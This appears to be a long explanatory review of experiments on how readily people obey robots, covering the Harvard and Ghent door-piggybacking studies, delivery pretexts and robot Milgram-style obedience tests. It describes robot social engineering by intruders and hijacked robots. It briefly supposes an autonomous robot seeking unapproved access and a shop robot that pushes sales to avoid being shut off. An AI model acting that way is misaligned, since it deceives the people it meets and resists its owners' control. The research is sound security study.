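# How readily people obey requests from robots and other embodied AI agents

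## What a robot's request is and how compliance is measured

A wheeled robot with no swipe card and no escort stands outside the locked door of a student dormitory. When a resident walks up, the robot asks in a synthesised voice, "Hello! Would you let me in?" If the resident stops, the robot repeats the question. If the resident ignores it and keeps walking towards the door, it adds "Please!" The resident has a few seconds to decide whether to hold the door for it.

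*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would let a robot into two Harvard dormitories. The experiment belongs to the field of human-robot interaction, but it draws on a problem from information security, which is that a locked door keeps strangers out only if the people with keys refuse to let them in. Other researchers have had robots ask people for personal details, order them to continue tedious work, or tell them to do odd and mildly destructive things. These studies examine how often people do what a robot asks and what makes them more or less likely to do it.

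### Where people now meet robots

*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, puts sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025. Transport and logistics robots made up 117,500 of them. Hospitality robots came second and cleaning robots third. Most of the hospitality robots guide visitors, give information in public places or let a distant person appear on a screen. About 7,000 of the robots sold were full-size humanoids, meaning human-shaped robots taller than 140 centimetres.

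These figures cover one year's sales, so they don't give the number of robots in use. They come from a sample of 238 suppliers, which IFR does not scale up to the whole industry, and IFR warns against comparing one year's report with another's. The transport category combines deliveries with the movement of materials, so it doesn't show how many robots meet residents at their doors. Still, these robots work in a different setting from the five million industrial robots counted in IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which the public rarely encounters. Humanoids get attention far out of proportion to their numbers. idw's *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026), a German research release on the same yearbook, says that this is the first edition to count them and that their practical use is at the stage of first pilot projects.

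### The terms

An *embodied AI agent* is a physical machine, such as a wheeled or humanoid robot, that senses, moves and communicates under the control of an AI system. A voice assistant on a phone falls outside this definition because it has no body. Strictly speaking, many of the robots in the experiments also fall outside it, because a person was secretly controlling them.

*Compliance* means doing what another party asks while free to refuse. *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025) bases its experiment on this definition. The researchers told students that a session was over and left them waiting for their course credits. A robotic service table then rolled in with a tablet that invited them to answer a 300-question questionnaire voluntarily. *Obedience* is compliance with an order from someone or something presented as having authority. The dormitory robot made a request,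 whereas a robot that guards an exit and tells people to use another door gives an order, which may feel different to refuse.

*Piggybacking* is following an authorised person into a secure area with that person's consent, and *tailgating* is doing so without it. The robot was too slow to tailgate into the dormitory before the door closed, so it could enter only if somebody held the door or pressed the wheelchair button.

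*Social engineering* means getting access or information by manipulating people rather than by breaking a lock or hacking software. It usually needs a *pretext*, a false role or reason that makes the request look legitimate, such as a delivery. *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (Montañez Rodriguez, Atyabi and Xu, 2022) uses a model of persuasion to explain the effect of a good pretext. In this model, people either judge quickly, by rules of thumb, or analyse slowly and with effort. Trust keeps them judging quickly and suspicion pushes them to analyse, so the attacker has to avoid raising suspicion. The paper also reports that most studies of social engineering in the physical world rest on anecdotes, and it uses research on scams to fill the gap. This makes the robot experiments more valuable, since they record refusals as well as successes.

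*Overtrust* is relying on a robot more than its abilities or intentions warrant. A common definition of trust in automation concerns whether a machine will help a person reach their own goals, but a resident asked to let a robot in has no goal that the robot serves. Booth and colleagues therefore defined overtrust as the unfounded belief that the robot is neither deceptive nor dangerous, and counted every successful entry as an instance of it. But an entry alone doesn't show that the resident held this belief, which observers can only infer, because people also open doors for other reasons.

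### Robot social engineering

In *Robot Social Engineering*, Postnikoff and Goldberg (2018) brought research on social engineering and social robots together under one name. They argued that robots can already persuade, command and lie well enough to carry out social engineering attacks, and that defences should be developed. Postnikoff's thesis, also titled *Robot Social Engineering* (2020), develops the idea at length. It defines robot social engineering as social engineering performed by a social robot, meaning a physical, autonomous agent that communicates with people on a social level.

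Much of this carries over from human con artists, but the thesis describes some features specific to robots. A robot normally has cameras and microphones, so it can record a target without hiding them. People are also poor at guessing what a robot can sense. In one experiment that Postnikoff cites, most participants were surprised to learn that the robot they had watched on video could see behind itself. A robot's appearance can also support its pretext. If it is in the colours of a well-known delivery firm, people may assume that the firm sent it.

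Postnikoff ran no new experiments for the thesis but reinterpreted existing ones as attacks, and concedes that some needed extra framing to fit. The thesis also defines social engineering very broadly. It follows the security writer Christopher Hadnagy, who defines it as manipulating a person into an action that "may or may not be" in that person's interest. This includes a shop robot that offers a hesitant customer a discount coupon, a case Postnikoff discusses. For building security, a narrower definition that separates honest requests from deceptive ones is more useful. A delivery robot that says it has a delivery is asking for help if that is true and carrying out an attack if it is not, and the person at the door can't tell which from the robot's words.

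### Three askers at the same door

The robot at the door may belong to an intruder who steers it from outside the building, or has programmed it, and uses it to make the entry look legitimate. In that case its claim to be allowed in is false. A call to the building's manager would reveal this, but only if the resident makes the call and the manager knows which robots the building uses.

It may also be an authorised robot that an outsider has hijacked. The machine, its markings and its place on the manager's list are all genuine, so the same phone call would clear it. Postnikoff thinks takeover sets robots apart from human accomplices. A bribed or deceived employee keeps some control over what they do, but whoever seizes a robot's controls immediately gets its identity, relationships and social position, even if the takeover is brief. The attack works best if the robot goes on behaving roughly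 as usual, because people are likely to question a robot that starts entering rooms it has always avoided. In *Robotnikoff at Troopers Robots Security and Privacy Part 2*, Postnikoff used compromised, remotely operated robots to demonstrate social engineering live at a security conference. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes how an attacker could also physically attach a weapon, or a device for stealing data from the wireless network, to a robot that has privileged access to a hospital or office.

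In the remaining case, no outsider is involved and the robot's own AI system makes the request. Usually the request will be innocent, as when a robot delivering a parcel to the fourth floor cannot open the door. But the system may also request access that its task does not require or its owner never approved. Postnikoff imagines a shop robot that pushes sales to avoid being shut off. To catch improper requests, someone would have to check whether the robot should be going through that door at that time. Checking its identity would not help, because its identity is genuine and no one has tampered with its controls. In 2020, Postnikoff left open whether fully autonomous robots of this kind were feasible yet, but included them in the definition to allow for future developments.

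A passer-by has few ways to tell these requesters apart. Postnikoff came across a robot at Incheon Airport that scanned boarding passes, photographed travellers and emailed them the pictures. It had a decal with the airport's name, but nothing showed who could confirm that it belonged there. In the Harvard experiment, a hidden person always drove the robot, but 49 of the 87 participants whose opinions Booth and colleagues report believed it was acting autonomously.

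### Trust in a questionnaire and trust in an act

Researchers can measure trust in a robot by asking people, watching what they do, or recording bodily signals such as heart rate, according to *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025). They mostly ask people. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust and the unease that almost-human machines cause, found 46 studies that relied on self-report alone and seven that inferred trust from decisions or actions. In five of those seven, participants made decisions about a hypothetical scenario or a static image and never interacted with an agent. Researchers also do not agree on what to ask. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) found that 26.5% of the studies it reviewed used questions the researchers had written themselves, 20.6% used validated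 scales, and 23.5% combined several kinds of measure.

One of the scales in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) had an internal consistency of 0.95 out of a possible 1, which means that its items agreed closely with one another. But people filled it in afterwards, and the study cautions that such answers may miss how trust shifts from moment to moment. This is a limitation for studying requests made at a door, where a person's trust at the time of the request is what matters.

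Booth and colleagues recorded whether people helped the robot, then interviewed them and asked them to rate their trust in autonomous systems from 1 to 5. The correlation between trust and helping was 0.38, so the ratings account for roughly 15% of the variation in who helped. Even this modest link is hard to interpret. The question was about autonomous systems in general, and it came after the encounter, so people who had just held the door for the robot may have adjusted their answers to match. In 18 of the 72 trials, participants opted out of the interview, so the study has no trust ratings for them.

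Whether someone obeys a robot is an imperfect measure of trust, because a person may hold a door for it out of politeness or curiosity, or, as one Harvard resident admitted, to get a Snapchat video. Finding out why people comply therefore requires asking them, even though self-reports have their own flaws. For the narrower question of whether a robot can get into a building, compliance is the right measure, because the robot gets in whatever the person's reason.

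Measured compliance depends on which actions researchers count. Faber and colleagues compared two versions of their robotic table. Seventeen of 22 students picked up the tablet from one version and 15 of 22 from the other, a difference well within chance. But the students could stop after every 25 questions, and the number they answered differed significantly between the versions. If the researchers had counted only whether students picked up the tablet, they would have concluded that the design made no difference. Compliance rates also depend on whether researchers count people or trials. The 72 trials at Harvard involved 108 people, because some arrived in groups, and each group could open the door only once.

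### The person behind the robot

Most of these experiments use the *Wizard of Oz* method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that appears to act by itself. Postnikoff traces the technique to a 1984 paper on computer programs that seemed to understand English. The experimenter secretly intercepted what participants typed and supplied the answers. In robotics, the hidden person steers the robot and often chooses what it says. The operator at Harvard watched through live video and sent the robot stock phrases such as "Yes", "No" and "My name is Gaia". Faber and colleagues drove their table with a PlayStation controller, after telling participants that robots moved freely around the laboratory.

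The method lets researchers show every participant nearly the same behaviour and test a kind of robot before anyone has built one that works unaided. However, the results show only how people respond to a machine that looks a certain way and says certain words, regardless of what chooses the words. TechTarget's *Robot social engineering works because people personify robots*, a report on Postnikoff's research from 2018, concludes that an attack can succeed with or without AI because people treat robots as social beings anyway.

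That partly justifies applying the findings to all three askers. An intruder's remotely driven robot is almost exactly what the experimenters built. A hijacked robot has spent months around the people it asks without harming them, which most of the experimental robots had not. An AI system that chooses its own words differs most from the experiments, because it can answer an objection, change its story or try again with the next person, and a list of stock phrases allows very little of this. Robots outside the laboratory can also have a hidden operator, since IFR reports that most current uses of humanoids remain specialised and often need a human to operate the robot from a distance.

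### Reading a small rate

Many experiments in this field put only ten or twenty people in each condition, so the percentages they report are less precise than they look. If a robot asks ten people to open a door and four do, the observed rate is 40%. The true rate, meaning the share who would comply if everyone similar could be tested in the same situation, could be quite different.

A *95% confidence interval* is the range of true rates compatible with the data. One standard way to find it, the Wilson method, includes every possible true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. The standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a sample of *n* people, is roughly how far the observed rate typically falls from *p*. If four of ten people let the robot in, the observed rate is 0.40. A true rate of 17% has a standard error of 0.119, and 0.17 + 1.96 × 0.119 is about 0.40,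 so 17% is roughly the lower limit. A true rate of 69% has a standard error of 0.146, and 0.69 − 1.96 × 0.146 is also about 0.40, so the interval runs from about 17% to 69%. The more cautious "exact" method gives 12% to 74%. Four in ten is therefore compatible with either a robot that most people turn away or one that most people let in.

The "95%" means that if researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Larger samples narrow the interval, but slowly. If 40 out of 100 people comply, it still runs from 31% to 50%. Unanimous compliance in a small sample is weaker evidence than it seems, because even when ten out of ten people comply, the Wilson interval extends down to 72%.

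Small samples also make comparisons between groups unreliable. When two groups of ten or fifteen show "no significant difference", a large difference may still exist. A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for the use of students in place of hospital staff, the novelty of a talking robot, or participants who know they are in an experiment and try to do what the experimenter wants.

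## Field experiments at locked doors

Two research teams have put a robot outside a real locked door and counted how many people let it in. Booth and colleagues did this at Harvard in March 2016, and researchers at Ghent University later did it at an office entrance. In both studies the robot spoke to people who were going through the door anyway, so the results come closer than any laboratory experiment to showing what would happen if an unfamiliar robot turned up at a building. Both studies are small, and some conclusions people draw from them are based on a handful of encounters.

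### Two Harvard dormitories

The Harvard experiment took place at Quincy House and Pforzheimer House, which have 350 to 500 residents each. Residents need a card to get in. A sign at every entrance discouraged piggybacking, and each house had a security guard on duty, either on patrol or in an office. Harvard had received several bomb threats over the previous four years. Less than a week before the study, all its students received an email warning them about thieves who piggyback into buildings, though presumably they had received no warnings about robots.

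The robot was a TurtleBot, a knee-high research machine on wheels, and the researchers ran it between seven in the evening and midnight. News of it spread quickly, so they moved between the two houses and excluded about ten people who had already heard about the study.

The researchers predicted that if residents were thinking about security, they would let the robot out more readily than in, and would let it in more readily if it had an obvious reason to be there. They randomly assigned whoever arrived to one of three versions of the encounter. In the first, the plain robot stood outside and asked to come in. In the second, it stood inside and asked to go out. In the third, it stood outside disguised as an agent of Robot Grub, a fictitious food delivery start-up. It carried a large box of cookies from a late-night bakery that the students knew, in a clear case etched with the start-up's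 web address, and added, "I am making a delivery."

Of the 108 participants, 47 arrived alone and 61 arrived in 25 groups. Nineteen of the groups were pairs and the largest had five people.

| Request | Who was asked | Helped | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, to enter | Individuals | 3 of 16 | 19% | 4% to 46% |
| Plain robot, to enter | Groups | 10 of 14 | 71% | 42% to 92% |
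| Plain robot, to leave | Individuals | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% |
| Plain robot, to leave | Groups | 1 of 1 | – | – |
| Delivery robot, to enter | Individuals | 16 of 21 | 76% | 53% to 92% |
| Delivery robot, to enter | Groups | 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |

The intervals come from the exact method. Altogether, 42 of the 72 trials ended with somebody helping the robot.

Most people said nothing to the robot. Lone residents typically walked cautiously past or patiently held the door, while groups tended to laugh or talk about how weird or cool the robot was. One resident backed away and went in by another door about 20 metres across the courtyard. Another froze, shouted for the security guard and ran towards him. The guard knew about the study and let both the resident and the robot in, but the researchers counted this as a refusal because the resident had not helped. They describe no other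 case of somebody reporting the robot.

*In automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, reports that only one of the 108 participants asked whether the robot had card access. That person, who was in a group, asked, "Do you have swipe?" The robot repeated its request without answering, and the group let it in. The question came up only once in the 61 trials where the robot asked to enter.

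### Entering and leaving

Individuals let the plain robot out 40% of the time and in 19% of the time, a difference in the direction the researchers had predicted. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.181), and Booth and colleagues concluded that people were "as likely" to help the robot leave as enter. But a non-significant difference doesn't show that the two were equally likely.

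A p-value of 0.181 means that if there were really no difference, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur about 18% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard. But failing to rule out chance is not evidence that the two rates are equal. One standard method for comparing two small samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −12 to +52 percentage points. The data are therefore consistent both with residents not caring which way the robot is going and with residents being far more careful about letting it in.

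The experiment was too small to show whether people help a robot leave more readily than they help it enter. Researchers would need about 70 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 21 points, and this comparison had 16 and 10. In the paper's estimate, the odds of help were 3.16 times as high for leaving as for entering, a medium-sized effect on the scale it uses. The abstract of Booth's undergraduate thesis, which reports the same trials, swaps the two rates by mistake, so the robot appears to get in more easily than it gets out.

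The six people out of ten who did not let the robot out probably weren't worried about security, since a robot leaving a dormitory poses little threat to it. Booth and colleagues suggest that the plain robot had no visible purpose and people saw no point in dealing with it. If that is right, many of the 13 lone residents who kept the robot out were also ignoring something they didn't understand rather than guarding the door, and they might have let it in if it had given them a reason.

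People who believed the robot was autonomous were not significantly more or less likely to help it than people who suspected a human operator (p = 0.459). This is mildly encouraging for applying the results to robots that really are autonomous, but the study could have missed a moderate difference. Participants who suspected an operator were more likely to speak to the robot (23 of 38) than those who thought it was autonomous (16 of 49).

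### The delivery pretext

The evidence that the cookie disguise helped is much stronger. Individuals let the plain robot in 3 times out of 16 and the delivery robot 16 times out of 21, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Across individuals and groups, the delivery robot's odds of getting in were nearly seven times the plain robot's (p = 0.001). Location does not seem to explain this. Individuals let the delivery robot in 7 times out of 11 at Quincy House and 9 times out of 10 at Pforzheimer House, a difference that could easily be chance.

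The interviews suggest that the disguise worked by removing the doubt about the robot's purpose that had led people to walk past. Many of the people who met the plain robot at the entrance called the situation "weird" or said they could not work out its purpose. Almost everyone who met the delivery robot thought it was delivering cookies, and none of them gave uncertainty about its purpose as a reason for helping or refusing.

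The delivery story also worked without any checking, and no resident had to find out who had ordered the cookies. Robot Grub had a website, but it described the service as "Coming soon to a campus near you", so a resident who looked it up at the door would have had good reason to wonder why the robot was already there.

The experiment can't show which part of the disguise mattered, because the delivery version differed from the plain one in its branding, its cargo and its extra line of speech. People may have responded to the explanation, the appearance of a real company or the cookies. "Everyone loved the robot when it was delivering cookies," Booth told Harvard SEAS. A robot that said it was delivering a replacement router might do less well, or it might do just as well because any delivery makes sense at a door. Which feature worked matters less to building managers than to scientists,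 since an intruder can cheaply copy all of them.

### Office staff in Ghent

Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020), in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, ran a similar test on people at work in a building in central Ghent. The lower three floors hold a library and other public space, and the top floor houses a technology incubator and a microelectronics research institute. Staff used personal badges to enter the secure area and had strict instructions to let nobody else in. The robot was Pepper, a humanoid with large eyes, about 1.2 metres tall. A hidden operator steered it with a game controller and spoke through it in an altered voice, so, unlike the TurtleBot, it was not limited to stock phrases.

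The robot Pepper asked passers-by to hold the door open. Of 20 people, eight let it in, four challenged it and refused, and eight ignored it. The paper calls this robotic tailgating, but it was piggybacking because staff held the door. Kaspersky's *Social exposure* (2019), a press release from the security company that worked with the university on the research, says that the staff who complied unlocked the door and kept it open.

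Eight people out of 20 gives a confidence interval of 19% to 64%, so a building manager can't tell from this result whether a minority or a majority of staff would let such a robot in. The result does show that strict instructions did not bring the rate close to zero. It is unknown whether the instructions helped at all, because there was no comparison group without them.

The people who ignored Pepper did not let it in, but they left it at the door, free to ask the next person. If a challenge ends the attempt and being ignored does not, only 12 of the encounters were decisive, and the robot gained entry in eight of them. At that rate, a robot that kept asking would get through the door before anyone stopped it about two times in three. This estimate is very rough, with an interval from 35% to 90%, and it assumes that each person decides independently. Still, it is a better guide to the risk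 than the 40% figure, in which being ignored counts as being turned away.

The researchers later dressed Pepper as a pizza courier and put it at the same entrance around lunchtime. The pizza gave it a clear role and an excuse for needing help, since its hands were full. Staff let it in every time, in about a dozen encounters. If there were exactly 12, the lower end of the confidence interval for the admission rate is 74%.

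This looks like an even stronger pretext effect than the one at Harvard, but the comparison is weaker because the Ghent team did not randomly assign people to the two versions. The courier came later, when some staff may already have seen Pepper or heard about it, and at an hour when people expect food. The team describes the door study in a few paragraphs of a three-page paper, which also covers two small experiments on personal information and unsafe office tasks. The team does not report how many of the encounters involved groups.

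The two studies agree fairly well. Across individuals and groups at Harvard, people admitted the plain robot in 13 of 30 trials (43%), close to Pepper's 40%. When the robots had a delivery to make, people admitted the Harvard robot in 24 of 31 trials and Pepper in all of its trials. The robots, buildings and people were different, and the students had signs and emails while the staff had strict orders. The delivery pretext worked in both places despite these differences, which is the best reason to think it would work elsewhere.

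### Why groups opened the door more often

At Harvard, groups let the plain robot in 71% of the time and individuals 19%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). Wolfert and colleagues also noticed that larger groups were more willing, but give no figures.

Some of this difference arises because a robot that meets a group needs only one person to open the door. If each person would independently open it with probability *p*, at least one person in a group of *n* would do so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 0.19, that is 34% for a pair and still only 65% for a group of five, and most of the groups at Harvard were pairs. If the true rate for the groups were 34%, 10 or more of the 14 would admit the robot in only about one experiment in 200.

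So the groups seem to have done more than give the robot extra chances. But the 19% in this calculation comes from just 16 people. If the true rate for individuals were 46%, the top of its confidence interval, pairs would let the robot in 71% of the time without any group psychology. The rate for groups is also uncertain. It could be as low as 42%, which pairs would reach if each person opened the door 24% of the time. For extra chances to explain everything, both figures would have to be some way off, which is possible but unlikely.

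It is also unrealistic to assume that people decide independently, but correcting this makes the result harder to explain. Friends often react alike, which would bring a pair's predicted rate back down towards 19%. One cautious friend can also talk the others out of agreeing, which the formula omits.

The advantage of groups nearly disappeared with the delivery robot, which 80% of groups (8 of 10) and 76% of individuals let in. If each person in a pair decided independently at the individual rate, at least one would let the robot in about 94% of the time. With only ten groups, the gap between 80% and 94% could be due to chance, so the delivery trials neither support nor rule out a separate group effect.

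One proposed explanation is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each extra bystander reduces the responsibility that any one person feels. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* traces the idea to the psychologists Latané and Darley, who argued that people are less likely to help in an emergency when more bystanders are present, and notes that many later studies have confirmed this. At first sight, the idea predicts the opposite of what happened at Harvard, where people in groups helped the robot more.

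The theory fits only if the duty people share is guarding the door. A resident alone is the only person who can stop the robot, but in a pair, each can leave the awkward task of questioning it to the other, and if both do, it goes unquestioned. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* studied a similar situation in the laboratory, where one person was enough to enforce a rule. It found that diffusion weakened considerably when enforcing the rule cost some members of the group slightly less than others. It also describes an earlier field experiment in which people heard someone fall from a ladder. Students helped less when another person was present, but trained nurses did not. If the same holds at doors, a group that includes a porter or a resident tutor should be harder to get past than a group of equals, though nobody has tested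 this with a robot.

The door studies offer little direct evidence of diffusion of responsibility. Wolfert and colleagues write that Booth and colleagues observed it, but Booth's team observed only a difference in rates. They suggested that the groups showed groupthink, meaning that members kept their doubts to themselves, and raised diffusion of responsibility only to explain the people who mentioned bombs.

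A simpler possibility is that groups enjoy robots more. Fraune, Šabanović and Kanda (2019), in *Human Group Presence, Group Characteristics, and Group Norms Affect Human-Robot Interaction*, observed 2,714 people in a Japanese shopping mall where a humanoid robot gave directions. Groups interacted with it more often, for longer and more positively than individuals did. People who would not normally have approached it were more likely to do so if others in their group had. Preusse, Skulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Together We can Figure It out*, found a similar pattern with a Pepper robot outside a café on an American campus, where people in groups spoke to it far more than people on their own. They note that many studies have found this pattern but that the psychological reasons for it are still unclear.

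Neither the mall nor the café had a door to guard, so diffusion of responsibility for security can't explain what happened there. People may generally like robots more when they are with others, which could explain both those results and the Harvard ones. The trials in which the robot asked to leave might have separated the two explanations, but only one group left the dormitory during them. If groups open doors because they are having fun, they should let a robot out as readily as in, whereas if they do it because nobody feels responsible for security, being in a group should matter much less when the robot is leaving.

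### People who mentioned a bomb

In 15 of the 72 trials at Harvard, somebody said that the robot might be a bomb. People helped it anyway in 13 of those trials (seven of the eight individuals and six of the seven groups), and Booth and colleagues report that they did not seem to be joking. In the 57 trials where nobody mentioned a bomb, the robot got help 29 times (51%).

People mentioned a bomb in 13 of the 42 trials that ended in help and 2 of the 30 that ended in refusal, but this does not show that fear of a bomb makes people more helpful. The difference was not significant at the usual level (p = 0.078) once the researchers accounted for which version of the robot people had met and whether they were alone. The interviews may also have produced part of the difference. According to the paper's description of its methods, the researchers asked people who had helped, "What concerns or hesitations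 did you have?", but asked people who had refused why they had not let the robot through. The first question invites a list of worries, including ones the person had dismissed or had only just thought of, while the second can be answered with any single reason, such as not knowing what the robot was for.

Timing is also a problem, because Booth and colleagues counted people's remarks to the robot together with their answers in the interview afterwards. Someone who says "it could have been a bomb" a minute after holding the door may not have thought of a bomb while holding it. If participants declined the interview, any fears they had were recorded only if they voiced them at the door.

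The researchers suggest that people noticed the danger but assumed somebody else would deal with it, since a dormitory has guards and staff to look after students. None of the participants said this, though it is a reasonable guess and could apply even to the eight who were alone. But people may also have thought a bomb was possible but very unlikely, as most people do when they see an unattended suitcase.

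Even allowing for these objections, knowing that a robot could be dangerous did not reliably stop people from letting it through. Booth had expected people who saw the robot as dangerous to keep it out, but the results did not show this. People suspected a prank in eight trials and helped the robot in three of them. Eight trials are too few to tell whether suspecting a trick stops people more reliably than fearing an explosion.

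### Replications and the missing human

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either door study as of December 2026. The Harvard results are ten years old, and the researchers said the experiment needed repeating with other people and in other places.

The closest follow-up is *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022). At a university library in Nevada, the researchers recruited students to follow a remotely controlled delivery robot and drop off its packages. At one stop, the robot waited outside a common room that looked private. When the packages had no labels, 2 of 11 students working alone and both pairs of friends went in to make the delivery. When the packages carried an office holder's name, 5 of 7 students working alone and all 5 pairs went in.

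These results are in the same direction as the Harvard ones on groups and on the value of an apparent reason, but they are much weaker evidence. The difference between individuals and pairs with unlabelled packages had a p-value of 0.076, the lowest possible with only two pairs and four entries in total. The students had also agreed to take part in a test of the robot's navigation, which gave them a reason to cooperate that a resident at a dormitory door does not have.

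At another stop the robot led people to an emergency exit with a sign saying that an alarm would sound. Nobody opened it, even when the robot waited for a minute. This may not contradict the door studies, because the robot never asked. It only made a sound to show that it had arrived, and several participants had no idea what it needed. In a separate trial, people didn't understand that the robot needed a door opened unless it said so. When it nudged the emergency exit, all three people who saw this thought it was malfunctioning. A robot that can't explain itself may get less help than one that makes a polite request, which is one reason not to apply the Harvard and Ghent rates to silent machines.

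Novelty could have affected both door studies. Many people at Harvard stopped to photograph the robot or asked it to repeat itself for a video, and some came back with friends to see it again. Residents who meet a delivery robot every evening won't open the door just to film it. But the plain robot's strangeness also put people off, and familiarity would remove that obstacle. A resident who has already held the door for twenty genuine delivery robots has little reason to stop and think about the next one. Booth and colleagues add that residents would probably become less trusting if they heard that someone had used a robot in a real break-in. All of these effects are plausible, and the existing data can't show which is largest. People do still help unfamiliar robots, at least where no locked door is involved. During 15.5 hours of observation on a university campus, *Peek into the `White-Box'*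 (2025) recorded 29 occasions on which passers-by stepped in to help a robot that was uncertain what to do.

The samples are also narrow. The Harvard participants were 21 on average, and most were students. The Ghent study included employees, but only 20 in the main test, all from one building. Each team used a single robot, so neither can tell how much its results depended on that particular machine. A knee-high robot with no face may seem harmless because it is small, and Pepper's designers deliberately made it look childlike. People might respond differently to an industrial cart or a full-size humanoid.

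The most serious omission in both experiments is that neither team had a person without a card ask to come in at the same door, so neither can say whether people trust robots more than strangers. The airport tests that Booth and colleagues cite, in which undercover agents nearly always got in, took place in very different buildings. Reports from other dormitories suggest that human strangers do well there too. Six student journalists got into residence halls where they did not live 88 times in two days in April 2013, according to ucanews.live, the student news site of the University of Central Arkansas. One resident who let a reporter in explained, "I was just being polite." The article doesn't include the number of refusals, so it gives no success rate. Caltech (2026) warned its students that February about intruders in their residences, many of whom had followed residents in or got in because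 unsuspecting students opened the door.

The 19% is hard to interpret without a human comparison. If residents on their own would have let a stranger with no card into Quincy House 80% of the time, they were much more wary of the plain robot than of a person, and "overtrust" is a poor description of what they did. If they would have let the stranger in only 5% of the time, they admitted the robot more readily than they would a person. Booth and colleagues recognised that human trials would also help to explain the group effect by showing whether groups are more willing to open the door to anyone.

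## Laboratory experiments in which a robot gives orders

Laboratory experiments on obedience include a human comparison, which the door studies lack. Researchers assign some participants to a human experimenter and others to a robot, have both give the same orders, and measure whether people carry on when they would rather stop. In one experiment, participants obeyed the robot as much as the person, and in others they obeyed it about half as much or less. The results differ partly because the tasks differ and the samples are small. In all these experiments, researchers had also recruited the participants and put the robot in charge, which nobody had done for the robot at the dormitory door.

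### Milgram's experiment and its shorter version

Most of these experiments borrow their design from those the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. Participants believed they were helping with research on punishment and learning. Each acted as a "teacher" who tested a "learner" in another room and pressed a switch to give an electric shock after every wrong answer. The 30 switches ranged from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four *prods*, which were scripted phrases urging the teacher to continue. The first was "Please continue", and the last said the teacher had no choice but to go on. If the teacher still refused after the last one, the session ended.

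In one version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 participants went all the way to the highest shock, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. Accounts of Milgram's work usually quote this 65% rate, but he ran more than twenty versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% obeyed to the end. Eight features of the situation affected the rate, including the experimenter's legitimacy and distance from the participant.

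Ethics committees no longer allow the full procedure. Researchers now use "obedience lite", a milder version introduced by the psychologist Jerry Burger in 2009, which stops at the tenth switch, or 150 volts. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) describes how Grzyb and Doliński run it in Poland. They screen out people who handle stress badly, tell participants at least three times that they can leave and keep their payment, and give them a sample shock of 45 volts. They also leave out the learner's last cry, a demand to be released. These changes protect participants but also remove one of the strongest reasons to refuse, so more people can be expected to reach the end.

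### Ninety per cent under a professor and under a robot

*Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used the ten-switch version to compare a professor with a humanoid robot, each giving orders to 20 people. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten switches. One person refused the professor at the seventh switch and another at the ninth, while both people who refused the robot did so at the eighth.

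The experiment shows that most people in this situation will obey a robot's order to do something they believe is hurting a stranger. Of the 20 participants, 18 obeyed, and the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is 68%. The researchers also concluded that it made no difference whether a professor or a robot gave the orders, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

With only 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −21 to +21 percentage points, so the professor's true rate could be 95% and the robot's 78%, or the other way round. If the true rates were 90% and 70%, researchers would need about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. They would need roughly 150 in each to show that two rates near 90% are within ten percentage points of each other.

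Counting only the people who reach the last button can miss reluctance that shows up earlier, as happened in a later experiment by Grzyb and Doliński. They had some participants teach the learner before testing him, which they expected to make people more reluctant to give shocks. In this group, 31 of 40 participants pressed all ten buttons, compared with 36 of the 40 who only did the testing. More than twice as many people refused in the teaching group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.130), even with twice as many people per group as in the robot experiment. The number of prods the experimenter needed did differ significantly between the groups.

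### Eighty minutes of renaming files

The experiments that found the largest gaps between obedience to humans and obedience to robots used dull tasks. For *Placing robots in positions of authority* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba wanted a task that people would dislike but that would harm nobody, so they had participants change the extension of computer files from .jpg to .png by hand. The files came in batches that grew from 10 to 5,000, and nobody told participants how many batches there were.

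Two of the researchers, Young and Cormier, describe the deception in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). They told participants that a machine learning system needed as much data as they could provide, and that they could leave whenever they felt they had done enough. Participants heard this twice and read it once. Anyone who tried to quit received a series of prods that began with "Please continue. We need more data." and ended with the statement that the experiment required them to go on. If they gave in and later tried to quit again, the prods started over.

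Participants were told to rename files by either a human or a robot experimenter. The human was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The robot was a Nao, a humanoid 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice, which a hidden operator controlled from the next room. When the session ended after 80 minutes, 86% of participants under the human were still renaming files, compared with 46% under the robot. Participants argued with the robot, offered it compromises and pointed out that they had permission to leave, but many still carried on. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken.

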